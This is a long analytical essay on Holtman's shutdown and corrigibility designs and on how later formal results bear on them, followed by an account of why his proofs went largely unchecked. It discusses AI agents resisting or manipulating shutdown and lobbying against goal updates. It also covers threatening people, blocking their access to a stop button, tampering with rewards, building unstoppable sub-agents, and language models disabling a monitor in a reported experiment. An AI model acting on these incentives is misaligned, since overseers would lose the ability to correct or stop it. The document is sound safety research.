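Holtman applies the same method to an oracle, a system that answers questions about the future. An oracle that looks for the answer most likely to come true may choose one that makes itself true. For example, its prediction that a bank will fail could start a run that makes the bank fail. In Holtman's design, the oracle scores its answers in a planning world where people see only a blank screen, then shows the best one in the real world. The answer describes what would happen if nobody read it, so the oracle gains nothing from the answer's effect on readers.

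People in the real world never see a blank screen, so there are no recorded examples of what they do when they see one. An earlier oracle by Armstrong and O'Rourke solves this problem by actually hiding the answer occasionally. Holtman suggests that a good learning system might instead use cases in which people received answers to unrelated questions. He adds that if people with a blank screen would consult a second oracle, the answers become harder to interpret.

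The input-terminal agent has a similar problem, though he doesn't draw the parallel. Its plans depend on its predictions of how people would behave if they uploaded a new function and the agent ignored it. If the agent works as designed, that never happens, so the predictions are guesses. In the second car factory, they determine whether the agent lobbies.

### Indirect incentives and errors in the model

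Removing the direct incentive to control the button can leave powerful indirect ones. Holtman describes an agent with a stop button and the goal of making paperclips. It may consider threatening to kill everyone unless they help it. In the world the agent uses for planning, the button has no effect, but people don't know this, so they would reach for it instead of giving in. The threat works better if the agent first blocks their way to the button. If this makes the plan the best available, the agent will carry it out in the real world.

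He mentions two things that could prevent this. If the agent predicts that people will always reach the button first, it has nothing to gain from trying to block them. If the plan's expected reward exceeds the limit, the interlock stops the agent before it starts. Neither is certain. A plan with a moderate chance of success could be the best available and still fall below the limit.

Designers could also give the people in the planning world powerful weapons that real people lack, so that the agent expects to lose any fight. But Holtman warns that this may make the input-terminal agent more dangerous. The second car factory example suggests that the more damage the imaginary people can do when their terminal fails, the more the agent gains by keeping them from using the terminal.

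All of this assumes that L is reasonably accurate. The agent could damage the button because it mispredicts a side effect of another action or tries random actions to learn. Holtman concludes that no technique can reduce these risks to zero, and that policy debates will have to be about what level of risk is acceptable.

### Whether the agent maintains the button or terminal

Nothing in the design gives the agent a reason to keep the terminal working. In the planning world, a broken terminal is worth as much to the agent as a working one, apart from the value of its parts. If a storm cut the cable, the agent would gain nothing by repairing it or telling anyone. The agent does have a reason to take the terminal apart, because it could use the parts or, if it makes paperclips, the metal. Holtman would put the terminal far from the factory and keep a steady supply of spare parts and scrap closer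 by, so that dismantling the terminal is never the easiest way to get materials. This is the same approach as making f_c's button hard to disable, and it fails in the same way if the agent finds some other benefit in the terminal's parts.

The terminal also makes the equipment problem harder. With a stop button, the agent has to preserve only what the shutdown goal requires, but people can upload any function to a terminal. Holtman suggests a penalty based on how well the agent could serve each of a large set of possible goals, and he notes that people can adjust the penalty later through the terminal. They still have to guess what kinds of goals they may want.

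The planning agent is also less protective of its own computer than the f_c agent is of its reward function. In the planning world, the agent's actions come from the diagram, not from the modelled computer. If a plan wrecks the computer, the diagram still supplies the agent's later actions, so the damage does not count against the plan. In this respect the agent resembles the "ignorant" agent of Everitt and colleagues. The planning agent might even have a reason to break into the computer, because its reward depends on a paperclip count stored there, which it could replace with a huge number.

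Holtman proposes to cap the reward for each step and surround the computer with sensors. Suppose the cap limits the total that the agent could gain by tampering to B. A penalty of 200B for any detected intrusion is then enough to deter a plan with a 99% chance of going unnoticed, because the expected penalty is 2B. The agent uses its own estimate of that chance, so the penalty would not have stopped the robot with the polka dots.

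Sub-agents remain a problem too. The planning agent would probably build them without a stop button or interlocks, because these don't help maximise reward in a world where they have no effect. The limit on expected reward could stop the main agent before it finished building a very powerful sub-agent. But if the agent exceeds the limit only after the sub-agent has started running, the interlock stops the main agent but not the sub-agent. Holtman describes the general problem of stopping sub-agents in an emergency as unsolved.

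## What later theorems imply for the claimed proofs

Holtman's main theorems show that an agent with his correction term, f_c, acts like one that has only the normal goal before a button press, and like one that has only the shutdown goal afterwards. Other researchers have since proved theorems about the shutdown problem in their own models, and putting f_c into those models gives an independent check on what his proofs achieve.

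### Whether people give the right instruction

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, model the shutdown problem as a chain of events. The agent makes a first decision, a person asks it to shut down or doesn't, the agent makes a second decision, the system shuts down or keeps running, and the person ends up better or worse off. In their running example, a chatbot maximises the time a person spends talking to it. It can steer the conversation so that the person doesn't ask it to stop, and if they ask anyway, it can open a new chat window.

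They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if the person asks for shutdown, the system shuts down with probability 1, even if the request is one that would never arise in practice.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue would be worse for them.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would leave the person with an average utility of at least zero, the neutral level. This rules out an agent that makes itself indispensable.

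If an agent meets all three conditions, the person's expected utility is never below zero. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies. The result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, which has an expected utility of at least zero when the agent is cautious.

Carey and Everitt accept an earlier proof that indifference removes the agent's incentive to control the person's request. But they add that an indifferent agent may fail to preserve equipment it uses only for shutdown, fail to make sure it receives the correct instruction, or build incorrigible sub-agents. They cite Holtman's 2019 paper as one of the indifference methods, but their list of failures comes from Soares and colleagues. The algorithm Carey and Everitt analyse uses the 2015 correction term and has no equivalent of g_c, Holtman's penalty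 for letting a shutdown agent's prospects fall too low.

Their Proposition 16 gives four conditions under which the 2015 term produces a weaker form of instructability, where the system obeys every request that actually occurs:

1. Every first decision that is best for the normal goal, given no shutdown request, leaves the person vigilant.
2. Every such decision leaves the whole system able to shut down, including sub-agents.
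3. Whatever the agent does, the person might ask for shutdown and might not.
4. Whatever the agent does, shutdown leaves the person at zero or above on average.

The term f_c doesn't need condition 3, because it starts from the state after an actual press and never averages over cases without one. The penalty g_c can replace condition 2. In Carey and Everitt's model, the shutdown goal gives 0 if the whole system shuts down and −k if it doesn't. Suppose k is 1,000 and the threshold for g_c is −1. A first decision that creates an unstoppable sub-agent lowers a shutdown agent's expected utility to −1,000, which triggers the penalty of 10,000. Even the engine line that g_c didn't penalize in the car factory would count here, because this model defines "shut down" to cover every sub-agent. In a real factory, somebody would have to write that definition into the shutdown goal.

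Neither term helps with condition 1. In a counterexample by Carey and Everitt, the person prefers shutdown half the time. The agent can manipulate them first, which earns it a bonus, γ, under the normal goal. The manipulation sometimes stops the person from asking for the shutdown they want. With the 2015 term, the agent manipulates the person for any γ above zero and then obeys whatever they ask. The person's utility averages −1/4. An agent with f_c would do the same, because it maximises the normal goal before the button is pressed, and manipulation adds γ to that. The penalty g_c doesn't apply, because the shutdown mechanism still works and the person fails to use it.

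They also test causal indifference, a method they credit to Jessica Taylor that resembles Armstrong and O'Rourke's stand-in events. The agent adds the normal reward it would get if something forced the request to be "continue" to the shutdown reward it would get if something forced it to be "shut down". Because the shutdown reward counts, the agent prepares for shutdown and avoids building incorrigible sub-agents. In the counterexample, however, it too manipulates the person, because manipulation still earns γ and the harm comes through the person's request, which the calculation overrides.

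Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that guarantees instructability by maximising reward subject to constraints of obedience, vigilance and caution. But the definitions of vigilance and caution contain the person's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who had that function could simply build an agent to maximise it.

### Which of Thornley's conditions an indifferent agent breaks

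Thornley's first theorem concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out its six conditions, which in plain words are:

1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
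3. It favours a higher chance of the better of two prospects.
4. Moving probability between prospects that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
5. It predicts what it would choose later and uses those predictions to evaluate its present options.
6. It ranks two histories equally if they differ only in what it tried to do to the button.

An agent that meets these conditions will reliably prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will reliably cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

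In the car factory, with 19 steps left, an uncorrected agent values the future at 173 if the button isn't pressed and 86.5 if it is. If the chance of a press is 0.5, leaving the button alone gives an average value of about 130. Cutting the chance to 0.1 raises the average to about 164, so the agent prevents the press. Adding f_c raises the value after a press to 173 too. All options then average 173, and the theorem doesn't apply, because it covers only agents that prefer one of the two outcomes. Holtman's agent, an ordinary reward maximiser with an unusual reward, therefore doesn't have to break any of the six conditions.

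However, f_c also cancels the agent's reasons to prepare for the shutdown goal, for example by saving its electric equipment. The penalty g_c restores some of these reasons without changing the balance.

An outsider can also easily upset the balance. Suppose a customer promises a bonus worth 5 if nobody presses the button. After a press, an imaginary agent with the normal goal wouldn't get the bonus either, so f_c doesn't compensate for its loss. The future is now worth 178 without a press and 173 with one, so the theorem applies again and the agent prevents the press.

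The 2015 correction term breaks the sixth condition, because its size depends on the agent's first action. Suppose the coin lands tails and the button is pressed. The agent's total is 5 if it only watched the coin and 10 if it built the arm, even though the coin and the button end up the same way in both cases. Breaking this condition leads the agent to manage the news. Holtman's 2021 planning agent breaks the fifth condition instead, because it plans as if it will keep its present goal after a press, when it won't. This leads it to misjudge bets on its own later behaviour. The agent with f_c misjudges the same bets even though it meets the fifth condition.

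Thornley later proposed an agent that compares only histories of the same length, so that it won't give anything up merely to run for longer. Hudson (2025) objects in *Corrigibility Transformation* that such an agent may perform worse and that it treats even a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain. Armstrong's 2015 formula has a similar defect, since it values a button press as if the signal will fail.

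### Goals rewritten to accept updates

Hudson's own method converts a goal, G, into one that accepts updates. The designers first give the agent the ability to refuse any update at no cost. They then replace its reward for each action with

R_C = Q_G(s, a_0) + δ if the agent accepts updates

R_C = Q_G(s, a_0) if it refuses them

Here Q_G(s, a_0) is the total the agent could expect under G if it took this action in state s, refused any update, and kept pursuing G. The bonus δ is small and positive. The agent receives R_C when it chooses the action, before carrying it out, and gives no weight to later rewards.

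In the two-step car factory, Q_G is 40 for honest production and 38 for lobbying, the same totals as under the correction term and in the planning world. With δ at 0.1, building ten cars and accepting the update scores highest, at 40.1. All three methods value an action at what it would be worth if the goal change never took effect.

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same were the goal certain to survive updates sent through authorised channels. Holtman's main theorem of 2020 establishes nearly the same property for his agent. The two also rely on similar assumptions:

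| Assumption | Holtman, 2019 | Hudson |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never chooses to change its reward function | C1 | Not required |
| Rewards don't depend on which goal the agent holds | C2 | The goal must be "basic" |
| An action has the same effects whichever goal the agent holds | C3 | Condition 1, for comparing performance |

Hudson does not need C1 because the new goal depends only on the present choice. The agent receives its reward before its action can change anything, so it cannot increase that reward by tampering with the goal.

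Hudson calls a goal interruptible if the agent's best actions also stay the same when an update can cut an action short. A further theorem shows that, if the agent has a wide enough range of actions, only goals that reward the choice of an action, regardless of its results, can be interruptible. The factory agent's reward depends on a result, the number of cars made, so by this theorem f_c can't make the agent neutral about people stopping a production step halfway through. Holtman's proofs don't cover that case, because in his model a new goal takes over only between steps. Hudson agrees that an agent rewarded for results can be corrigible if its goal changes only between steps.

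The new goal shares some of f_c's weaknesses. In a footnote, Hudson warns that designers should attach at least a small penalty to disrupting the update channel, as Holtman did with his button. The method also assumes that refusing an update carries no penalty, which may not hold if people react to being ignored. In the three-step factory, where people react by disabling the petrol equipment, lobbying first once again scores higher than honest production, 58 to 50. Since R_C uses these totals, the agent lobbies, then accepts the update when it finally arrives.

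Hudson penalizes the agent for building a sub-agent that isn't corrigible, and sets the penalty higher than anything the agent could gain by doing so. This works in the model because the model includes a list of every action that creates such a sub-agent. Hudson leaves it to others to work out how to draw up that list in general.

Unlike Holtman, Hudson tested the method on language models, though only by describing the new goal in the prompt. Three models took coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, under threat of shutdown if a monitor detected that they planned to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time with the ordinary goal and 1% with the new one. They cheated about as often with either goal, as intended, because the method changes how an agent treats correction but leaves its original goal alone.

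### Five utilities in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes the opposite approach to indifference. The agent keeps its reason to avoid shutdown, and larger rewards for safe behaviour outweigh it. At each step, the agent can act on its own, wait for a person to approve an action, or switch itself off. Its reward is a weighted sum of five utilities:

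1. Deference: +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything it tells the person is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: a penalty for actions that change what it or others could later achieve.
5. The task itself, with a value between −B and B.

The weights, α_1 to α_5, fall in that order and must satisfy

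α_1 > α_3 + ½α_4 + Bα_5

α_3 > ½α_4 + Bα_5

α_4 > (2B/|c|)α_5

where |c| is the smallest caution penalty above zero. If B is 1 and |c| is 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough. In the worst case, waiting for approval instead of acting alone still gains the agent 2 × 34 − 2 × 22 − 21 − 2 = 1. It therefore always waits, whatever the task is worth.

Nayebi proves that in a single round this agent meets the first, second, third and fifth desiderata. But it meets the fifth in an unusual way, pursuing its task only through actions that a person has approved. In the car factory, somebody would have to approve each of the 25 production steps, whereas Holtman's agent works unsupervised until people press the button.

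This construction doesn't need C2 or C3, because Nayebi's formulas, unlike f_c, contain no imaginary agents with other goals. It still needs something like C1, because the theorems take the agent's values as fixed. Nayebi expects designers to hard-wire these values, and the 2026 workshop version adds a penalty for changing them. For the fourth desideratum, Nayebi assumes the result by defining sub-agent creation so that the new agent inherits all five utilities. Holtman, by contrast, argued that his agent would want sub-agents it could stop.

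The theorem for many rounds has a demanding condition. Each of three safety margins must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest reward possible in one round, where γ is now the discount factor. Nayebi explains that raising α_1 can make the first margin large enough if γ is below ½, and suggests capping rewards when γ is higher. But raising α_1 also raises the largest possible reward, which makes the other two margins harder to meet.

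The third margin is always smaller than α_4, and the conditions on the weights make the largest possible reward more than 4.5α_4. The theorem can therefore hold only if 9γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, so γ must be below 1/10. Such an agent values a reward in the next round at less than a tenth of the same reward now, whereas Holtman's factory agent values it at nine tenths. Capping the whole reward wouldn't extend the theorem to his agent, because the cap would shrink the safety margins too.

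The theorem also allows for errors in what the agent has learned, but its bound on the chance of failure multiplies those errors by a factor that grows with every round. With γ = 1/10 and 25 rounds, the factor is more than 10^24. The bound is therefore informative only for very short tasks or extremely small errors.

### Checking an agent after someone has changed it

Nayebi also asks whether anyone could check an agent after a hacker has overwritten its values. He proves that no computer program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. He imagines an agent that does something forbidden if a given program ever finishes, and otherwise stays idle. A general test for corrigibility could then be used to determine whether any program finishes, which is the halting problem, and no program can solve that for all cases.

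The result doesn't conflict with Holtman's proofs, which concern one kind of agent, with a known reward function and perfect planning. It is often possible to prove that a particular program finishes, even though no method works for all programs. The result matters where C1 fails. If the Bribal Cat replaced the factory agent's whole program with an unknown one, no general test could establish that the new agent would always obey the button. The same goes for a sub-agent whose program the factory agent buys from someone else. Nayebi proposes checking only a fixed number of steps and gives an efficient randomised test for doing so. Such a test could cover the car factory's entire 25-step run, but most machines have no fixed end date.

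### Whether any of these results contradicts Holtman

Nayebi's Proposition 1 comes closest to contradicting Holtman's claim that his agent, which maximises a single reward, satisfies all five desiderata. Nayebi concludes that no agent that maximises the discounted sum of a single reward can satisfy all five in every environment of a certain kind.

These environments contain a shutdown action, after which every reward is zero, and a rewiring action, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. They also contain catastrophic states that the reward function wrongly scores as positive. The proof shows that the agent resists shutdown, rewires itself, and enters a catastrophic state if that leads to enough reward.

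The first two steps don't carry over to f_c. The proof sets the value of shutting down at zero, which leaves out any compensation. It also counts the constant reward after rewiring as a gain. Holtman's agent would score that future by the function it holds now, so rewiring would be worth only the cars the rewired agent went on to build. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the proposition is about "hedonistic" agents, while Holtman's agent is "realistic". The third step shows that a badly specified goal leads to bad actions, which is the reason for having a button.

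Nayebi's own agent also maximises a single discounted sum, so the same argument would apply to it if its world contained a rewiring action with a large enough constant. Nayebi replies in the workshop version that the gaps between the weights make the safety utilities dominate the task. But those gaps limit only what the agent can gain from the task, not from rewiring.

Carey and Everitt write that no algorithm so far satisfies all of the criteria of Soares and colleagues. This doesn't contradict Holtman's claim, because the 2015 paper contains two lists of criteria. Holtman worked from the five formal desiderata, while Carey and Everitt refer to an informal definition with four parts. Under that definition, a corrigible agent should tolerate and preferably assist correction, not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserve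 the programmers' ability to correct it. An agent with f_c has no reason to repair its button and will manipulate people if the normal goal rewards doing so, so it fails the informal definition even if all of Holtman's proofs are correct.

Hudson objects to the model in Holtman's 2020 paper, likening it to earlier work that applies only when the modelled world leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals. The objection is partly right. The 2020 model leaves out the agent's outer reward function, which the 2019 model includes, but it does include the signal and the physical terminal.

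None of these results identifies a false step in Holtman's equivalence proofs. The remaining disagreements are about what a proof of corrigibility should establish. Carey and Everitt think it has to cover the person as well as the agent, because obedience is of little use to someone the agent has misled. A theorem about a reward function alone can't do that. Nayebi uses a simple case to show that a corrigible agent may not benefit the person. An action is worth −2 to the person and shutdown is worth −1, but the person approves the action anyway, so a perfectly corrigible agent leaves them with −2. Holtman accepts such outcomes.

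Thorstad drops the 2015 desiderata's rule against causing a shutdown request, because it may be good for an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe to encourage people to shut it down. By his standard, the factory agent whose arm presses the button after a lost gamble does nothing wrong by causing the press, but the agent that disables its button to build 1% more cars in one step still fails.

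## Why the claims received little scrutiny

In 2019, Holtman claimed to have built a safety layer for utility-maximising agents and proved it correct. Soares and colleagues had tried and failed to do this four years earlier, yet nobody seems to have publicly confirmed Holtman's proofs or found a mistake in them. Several people commented on the papers, and a few read parts of them closely. One critic described a case in which the 2019 agent does misbehave. But commenters rarely discussed the assumptions on which the proofs depend.

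### Who read the papers

Only Holtman was an outsider, since Armstrong worked at an Oxford institute and had co-written the 2015 paper.

Holtman posted his first paper as a preprint on 5 August 2019 and a revision on 3 April 2020. Armstrong and O'Rourke's 2017 paper and Holtman's 2021 paper also circulated as preprints. Holtman's 2020 paper, *Towards AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, went through peer review, and he thanked anonymous reviewers for comments that improved the presentation. He also thanked Armstrong, Carey, Everitt and David Krueger for feedback on drafts. Armstrong had invented indifference methods, and two of the others had published on closely related problems.

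This shows that experts read the paper, but not that anyone checked its theorems line by line. The version Holtman presented at AGI 2020, a conference on artificial general intelligence, is eleven pages long in the proceedings. Holtman's April revision listed a companion paper on "proofs, models, and reality" as forthcoming, so the reviewers may have seen only part of the mathematics.

On the forum where Holtman announced the 2019 paper, he had one long exchange, with a reader who had co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper about trained systems that develop goals of their own. The reader first thought the proposal was an agent whose goal concerns only abstract mathematical objects, then read more closely and saw that it was a correction term. Another commenter had not read the paper but pointed out that one of its abbreviations was already in use. The forum lists four later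 pages that link to the announcement, the most recent from June 2024.

The 2020 paper drew a better objection from a commenter on Holtman's announcement. The commenter argued that people who use a terminal and see nothing happen will try to fix the robot, which gives the agent a reason to avoid situations where people use the terminal. Holtman replied that this was the remaining incentive to manipulate people that he had simulated in his second car factory. The weakness was real, but the paper had already reported it.

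Later papers, such as Carey and Everitt's, mostly cite Holtman without examining his proofs. Hudson responds only to how Holtman's 2020 paper models the world. Hudson's abstract still says that the existing literature contains no goals that are both corrigible and competitive with alternatives. Nayebi claims the "first complete formal solution", but only for a small model called the off-switch game, so the claim is compatible with Holtman's.

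Armstrong's position did not bring his formal work much more attention. Holtman says that in 2019 he thoroughly searched the literature for mathematical papers on corrigibility. Yet neither his own paper that year nor a reading list he posted in 2022 mentions Armstrong and O'Rourke's 2017 paper. He did mention the 2017 paper when commenting on a draft about corrigibility by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, recalling its design as correct but limited to a particular case. Goldstein had criticised indifference methods in the draft as poorly suited to repeated changes of goal. Holtman replied that this limitation applied to the 2015 mathematics and that his 2020 design had removed it. He also asked Goldstein to add Armstrong to the 2015 paper's list of authors.

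Armstrong's informal proposals did attract detailed criticism, including test cases from forum commenters. He also claimed less than Holtman and published lists of defects in his own designs.

### An argument about an abstract

In 2021, Holtman published a forum post that mapped the different meanings of "corrigibility". One sentence said that researchers had since developed designs that provably met more of the 2015 desiderata, and linked to his 2019 paper. Yudkowsky, who had co-written those desiderata, replied that he had not seen the paper before and had not yet had a chance to look at it. He said he would be very surprised if it fulfilled the claims in its abstract, and warned readers not to accept such large claims without a careful look. Most of his other comments in the thread were about who had coined the word "corrigibility".

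Alex Turner, who had published theorems about why optimal agents tend to seek power, agreed with Yudkowsky. He suspected that Holtman had proved something much narrower than the word "corrigibility" suggested, namely that an agent would be indifferent to a "button pressed" event if the environment was known and the agent's model of the world contained that event in recognisable form. A broader result would be a breakthrough, he argued, because it would mean that AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, could be given any goal and would never resist shutdown. Turner also objected that Holtman's "superintelligent" agents were only optimal policies in toy environments.

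Holtman replied that both men were objecting before they had read the paper. He attributed this to a "utopian" hope, common on the forum and in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research, that mathematics would one day produce perfectly aligned agents with no remaining risk. In his view, anyone with that hope would be disappointed by every actual proof, because proofs have boundary conditions. His abstract had stated one of these conditions, that the layer works "in a large set of non-hostile universes", and much of the 35-page paper explored the others. He accepted Turner's description of the result as broadly correct and asked why anybody would have expected more.

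Turner answered that he had read about six pages, had half an hour in total, and was judging the abstract, not the paper's contributions. In the abstract, Holtman defined a corrigible agent as one that will not resist attempts by authorised people to change its goals, and said that the paper shows how to add this property to arbitrarily advanced agents. Turner read this as a claim about how real machines would behave once switched on. He offered a weaker reading, in which the layer "significantly increases the probability" of such behaviour, and Holtman said he had meant this.

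Turner's reading of the abstract was fair, because a reader could not learn from the abstract that "corrigible" means satisfying a particular list of formal properties. The weaker version doesn't describe the theorems either. They show that two idealised agents choose the same actions under stated conditions, and do not give a probability that a real machine will accept correction.

Holtman was right that nobody in the exchange had found a mistake. But in his summary of the paper, he wrote that he had defined six mathematical properties and proved that his agent met all six, when he had not proved the second, the third or all of the fourth. Anyone who had read those pages could have pointed this out, but the participants argued only about the abstract.

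Turner and Holtman did discuss one technical point. Turner asked how an agent that receives only a 0 or a 1 from its off switch could distinguish people pressing the button from a rock falling on it. Holtman said that he had deliberately not tried to make it do so. Any press stops the agent, because he didn't trust a learned classifier to recognise people in every future emergency. He thought some accidental stops were acceptable. Turner also had a broader worry that designers may not know how to locate an event like a button press inside the model that a powerful system has learned. Holtman thought that engineers already did this routinely for simple signals. He advised against building a system that might rebuild its whole way of reasoning.

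A third participant liked the paper and asked detailed questions about its notation, such as why Holtman avoided the usual symbols for conditional probability. Holtman replied that his notation suited proofs in logic, and that he had suspected the conditional notation was holding back progress on correction terms. The 2015 results support this suspicion to some extent, since managing the news results from conditioning on the button not being pressed.

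### A prize for a problem he considered mostly solved

In November 2022, a contest called the AI Alignment Awards offered prizes of up to $100,000. One of its two topics was the shutdown problem as Soares and colleagues had posed it. The organisers said they knew of only a handful of serious attempts on the contest's problems.

Holtman commented that the technical side of corrigibility was "mostly solved by now", even for artificial general intelligence, and that the open problem was how to force companies to use the solutions. He complained that people on forums preferred proposals in plain language to papers with proofs. When someone asked for links, he posted an annotated list of papers, three of them his own. In it, he wrote that the 2015 paper had "somehow launched the myth that corrigibility is super-hard". He advised readers to start with the paper on counterfactual planning and suggested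 they might skip the 2019 paper.

A sceptical reader replied that they probably had time to read only one paper and asked which result was the strongest. Holtman again recommended counterfactual planning. The reader promised to look at it, but expected Holtman's methods to make agents corrigible only by removing their ability to search for ways to reach a goal. The reader argued that an AI needs this ability to achieve things people can't. That objection doesn't apply to the planning agent, which searches as thoroughly as any other planner.

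Another reader started the 2019 paper anyway and, after reading less than half of it, reported a list of typographical errors, including broken subscripts in the equations. This reader took the paper to be a solution in a toy setting, but thought it would still be "a big deal" if Holtman had solved the version that the 2015 authors had failed to solve. The reader found "mostly solved" misleading as a statement about real systems, because designers don't know how to train a particular utility function into a machine. The reader also asked how the result could be reconciled with the impossibility results that the 2015 authors' institute was supposed to have proved.

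Holtman answered that no such results existed, because the 2015 paper shows only that one approach fails. He was right, and judging by the question, people had come to credit the paper with more than it showed. He also withdrew his 2019 claim that the failure was partly due to a model in which nothing can alter the agent's reward function. He now thought that the model had mattered little, and that the real mistake was to use a conditional probability where the calculation needed a counterfactual. That mistake explains why the agent manages the news, but not why it neglects its equipment, because the neglect also occurs under f_c, which does not condition on the button not being pressed.

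### Two attempts to find a failure

Other forum users later began to refer to "Holtman's neglected result", and one asked for a technical summary. A reader spent an hour or two on the 2019 paper and posted an explanation, which concluded that the paper doesn't solve corrigibility.

The verdict rested on two arguments. The first was that f_c is the 2015 correction term and therefore gives the agent no reason to preserve its shutdown mechanism. This is right about equipment and sub-agents, as Holtman's own simulations show, but it leaves out a difference in where the two calculations start. The second was that g_c, the penalty meant to protect equipment, makes shutdown more attractive without a matching change in f_c, so the agent would want to press its own button. Holtman replied that such an incentive would have appeared in his simulations as lobbying for an earlier press, but no such lobbying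 occurred. He was right, because the penalty is the same no matter when the button is pressed.

In a discussion of another shutdown proposal, a supporter praised Holtman's proofs and simulator as an improvement on the 2015 paper. A critic thought Holtman's formalism was substantially worse, because it used many time steps where two might do, which made every proof depend on recursive definitions, and because it assumed that the agent can observe everything. The critic had needed tens of minutes to work out what f_c does, and expected that a day or two of simplification would expose the same defects as in the 2015 paper.

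When the supporter pressed for an answer to a quick challenge, the critic proposed a test case. The agent first builds one of two machines, then makes no further choices. One machine makes a petrol car at every step forever. The other makes petrol cars until people press the button, then switches to electric cars. The critic predicted that an agent with f_c would prefer the machine that ignores the button.

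Holtman's formula confirms this. With 19 steps left after the press, and the same rewards and discount as in the car factory, the amounts are:

| Machine | Earned under R_S | f_c | Total after the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the button | −17.3 | 34.6 | 17.3 |
| Switches to electric cars | 8.6 | 0 | 8.6 |

If a second machine responds to the button directly, f_c gives the agent a reason not to build it. By the time the agent calculates f_c, the machine has already detected the press, so even an agent with the normal goal would get only electric cars from it, which are worth half as much. In Holtman's simulation of a second assembly line, however, the agent was indifferent because the line stopped only on a signal from the agent itself, which an agent with the normal goal would never send.

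The critic was less sure about g_c but suspected it would not help. It does help if its threshold suits the size of the machine. With a threshold of 0.5, the machine that ignores the button triggers the penalty of 10,000 in every step, while the machine that switches triggers it only in the first few steps, so the agent builds the machine that switches.

This one-paragraph example shows more about f_c than the whole argument over the abstract did. In it, f_c alone is worse than neutral, and the fourth desideratum depends entirely on g_c. The example doesn't refute the equivalence proofs, because an agent with only the normal goal would choose the same machine.

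### Why so few people checked

One of Holtman's own explanations is that the 2019 paper is full of dense mathematics, so he can't "fully fault the world" for neglecting it. The forum exchanges support this. One reader spent an hour or two on the paper and still misunderstood g_c, and another gave up on simplifying it. But the explanation is incomplete, because Holtman presented much the same results in two papers with more accessible mathematics. He says readers neglected those too, which upset him more.

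He also blames reputation. When he asked people why they believed that nobody knew how to build corrigible agents, they usually answered "because MIRI", the institute behind the 2015 paper, and further questions revealed that they had not read its technical papers. This is only his recollection, but Yudkowsky's comment and the question about impossibility results also suggest that reputation played a part. Strong doubt can also encourage scrutiny by giving people a reason to look for the mistake, as with the critic with the two machines, who expected to find a defect and found one.

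Holtman adds that a sceptic can always invent an environment in which a safety scheme fails, and then conclude that the real problem remains unsolved. This is a fair complaint about the Unstoppable Weasel, since no design could succeed against it, but it is weaker when the counterexample is a machine that responds to a button, since such machines are common in factories.

Disagreement over the word "corrigibility" clearly played a part. In the 2019 exchange, Holtman concluded that he and his commenter were discussing different properties. Holtman meant indifference to a button, while the commenter wanted an agent that keeps learning what people prefer and helps them correct it. Holtman later used the word in his technical papers only as a keyword. By 2023, some theorists also wanted a different property. In a comment on Akash's *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023), Carey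 wrote that corrigibility is not quite what a safety guarantee needs and recommended shutdown instructability instead. But the meaning of the word can't explain Yudkowsky's doubts, because he had helped write the list of desiderata that Holtman used. It also can't explain why the contest treated that list as an open problem.

The remaining explanations are inferences from the record. Holtman's lack of an institution seems less important than one might expect. Soares and colleagues published their paper only at a workshop, yet it became the standard statement of the problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke had an institute's support, but few people examined their theorems either. Holtman's independence probably mattered more afterwards, because he had no students or colleagues to continue the work when he moved on. By December 2023, he was advertising jobs at the AI Standards Lab. When people took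 up his "neglected result", he was busy with European AI policy and no longer had time to follow the forum.

A shift of interest towards trained systems explains more of the lack of scrutiny. The 2019 commenter thought Holtman was assuming an extraordinary ability to choose an agent's utility function. Adding the layer to a finished system could also go wrong, because the system might be too opaque for anyone to attach the layer, might act dangerously during training, or might learn to disable the layer. Holtman replied to the last point that the layer gives the agent an incentive to preserve it, though his own Bribal Cat shows how weak that incentive can be. People who share these doubts have little reason to check the proofs, because even a perfect proof would leave the hardest step undone. Holtman believes that most learning algorithms that plan with a model of the world already approximate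 his planning agent, which would supply much of the missing step, but in 2022 he had yet to write a paper arguing this.

Few people were available to check the claims. Holtman wrote in 2022 that almost nobody was working on corrigibility. Max Harms, who proposes training agents with corrigibility as their only goal, later told Robert Wiblin that effectively no one worked on it full time. Theorists such as Thornley, Hudson and Nayebi did return to the shutdown problem, but they built new models instead of auditing old ones. A researcher can usually publish a new theorem, but confirming someone else's proof may take a day or two and produce only a forum comment.

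The incentives to check such claims may be changing. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promises more than $100,000 in prizes for corrigibility research done that year, including arguments for approaches that the fund's founder doesn't share. A careful check of Holtman's proofs might qualify. The fund also warns that it is less likely to support work that makes corrigibility look safer than it is, which might well include work claiming that the technical problem is mostly solved.
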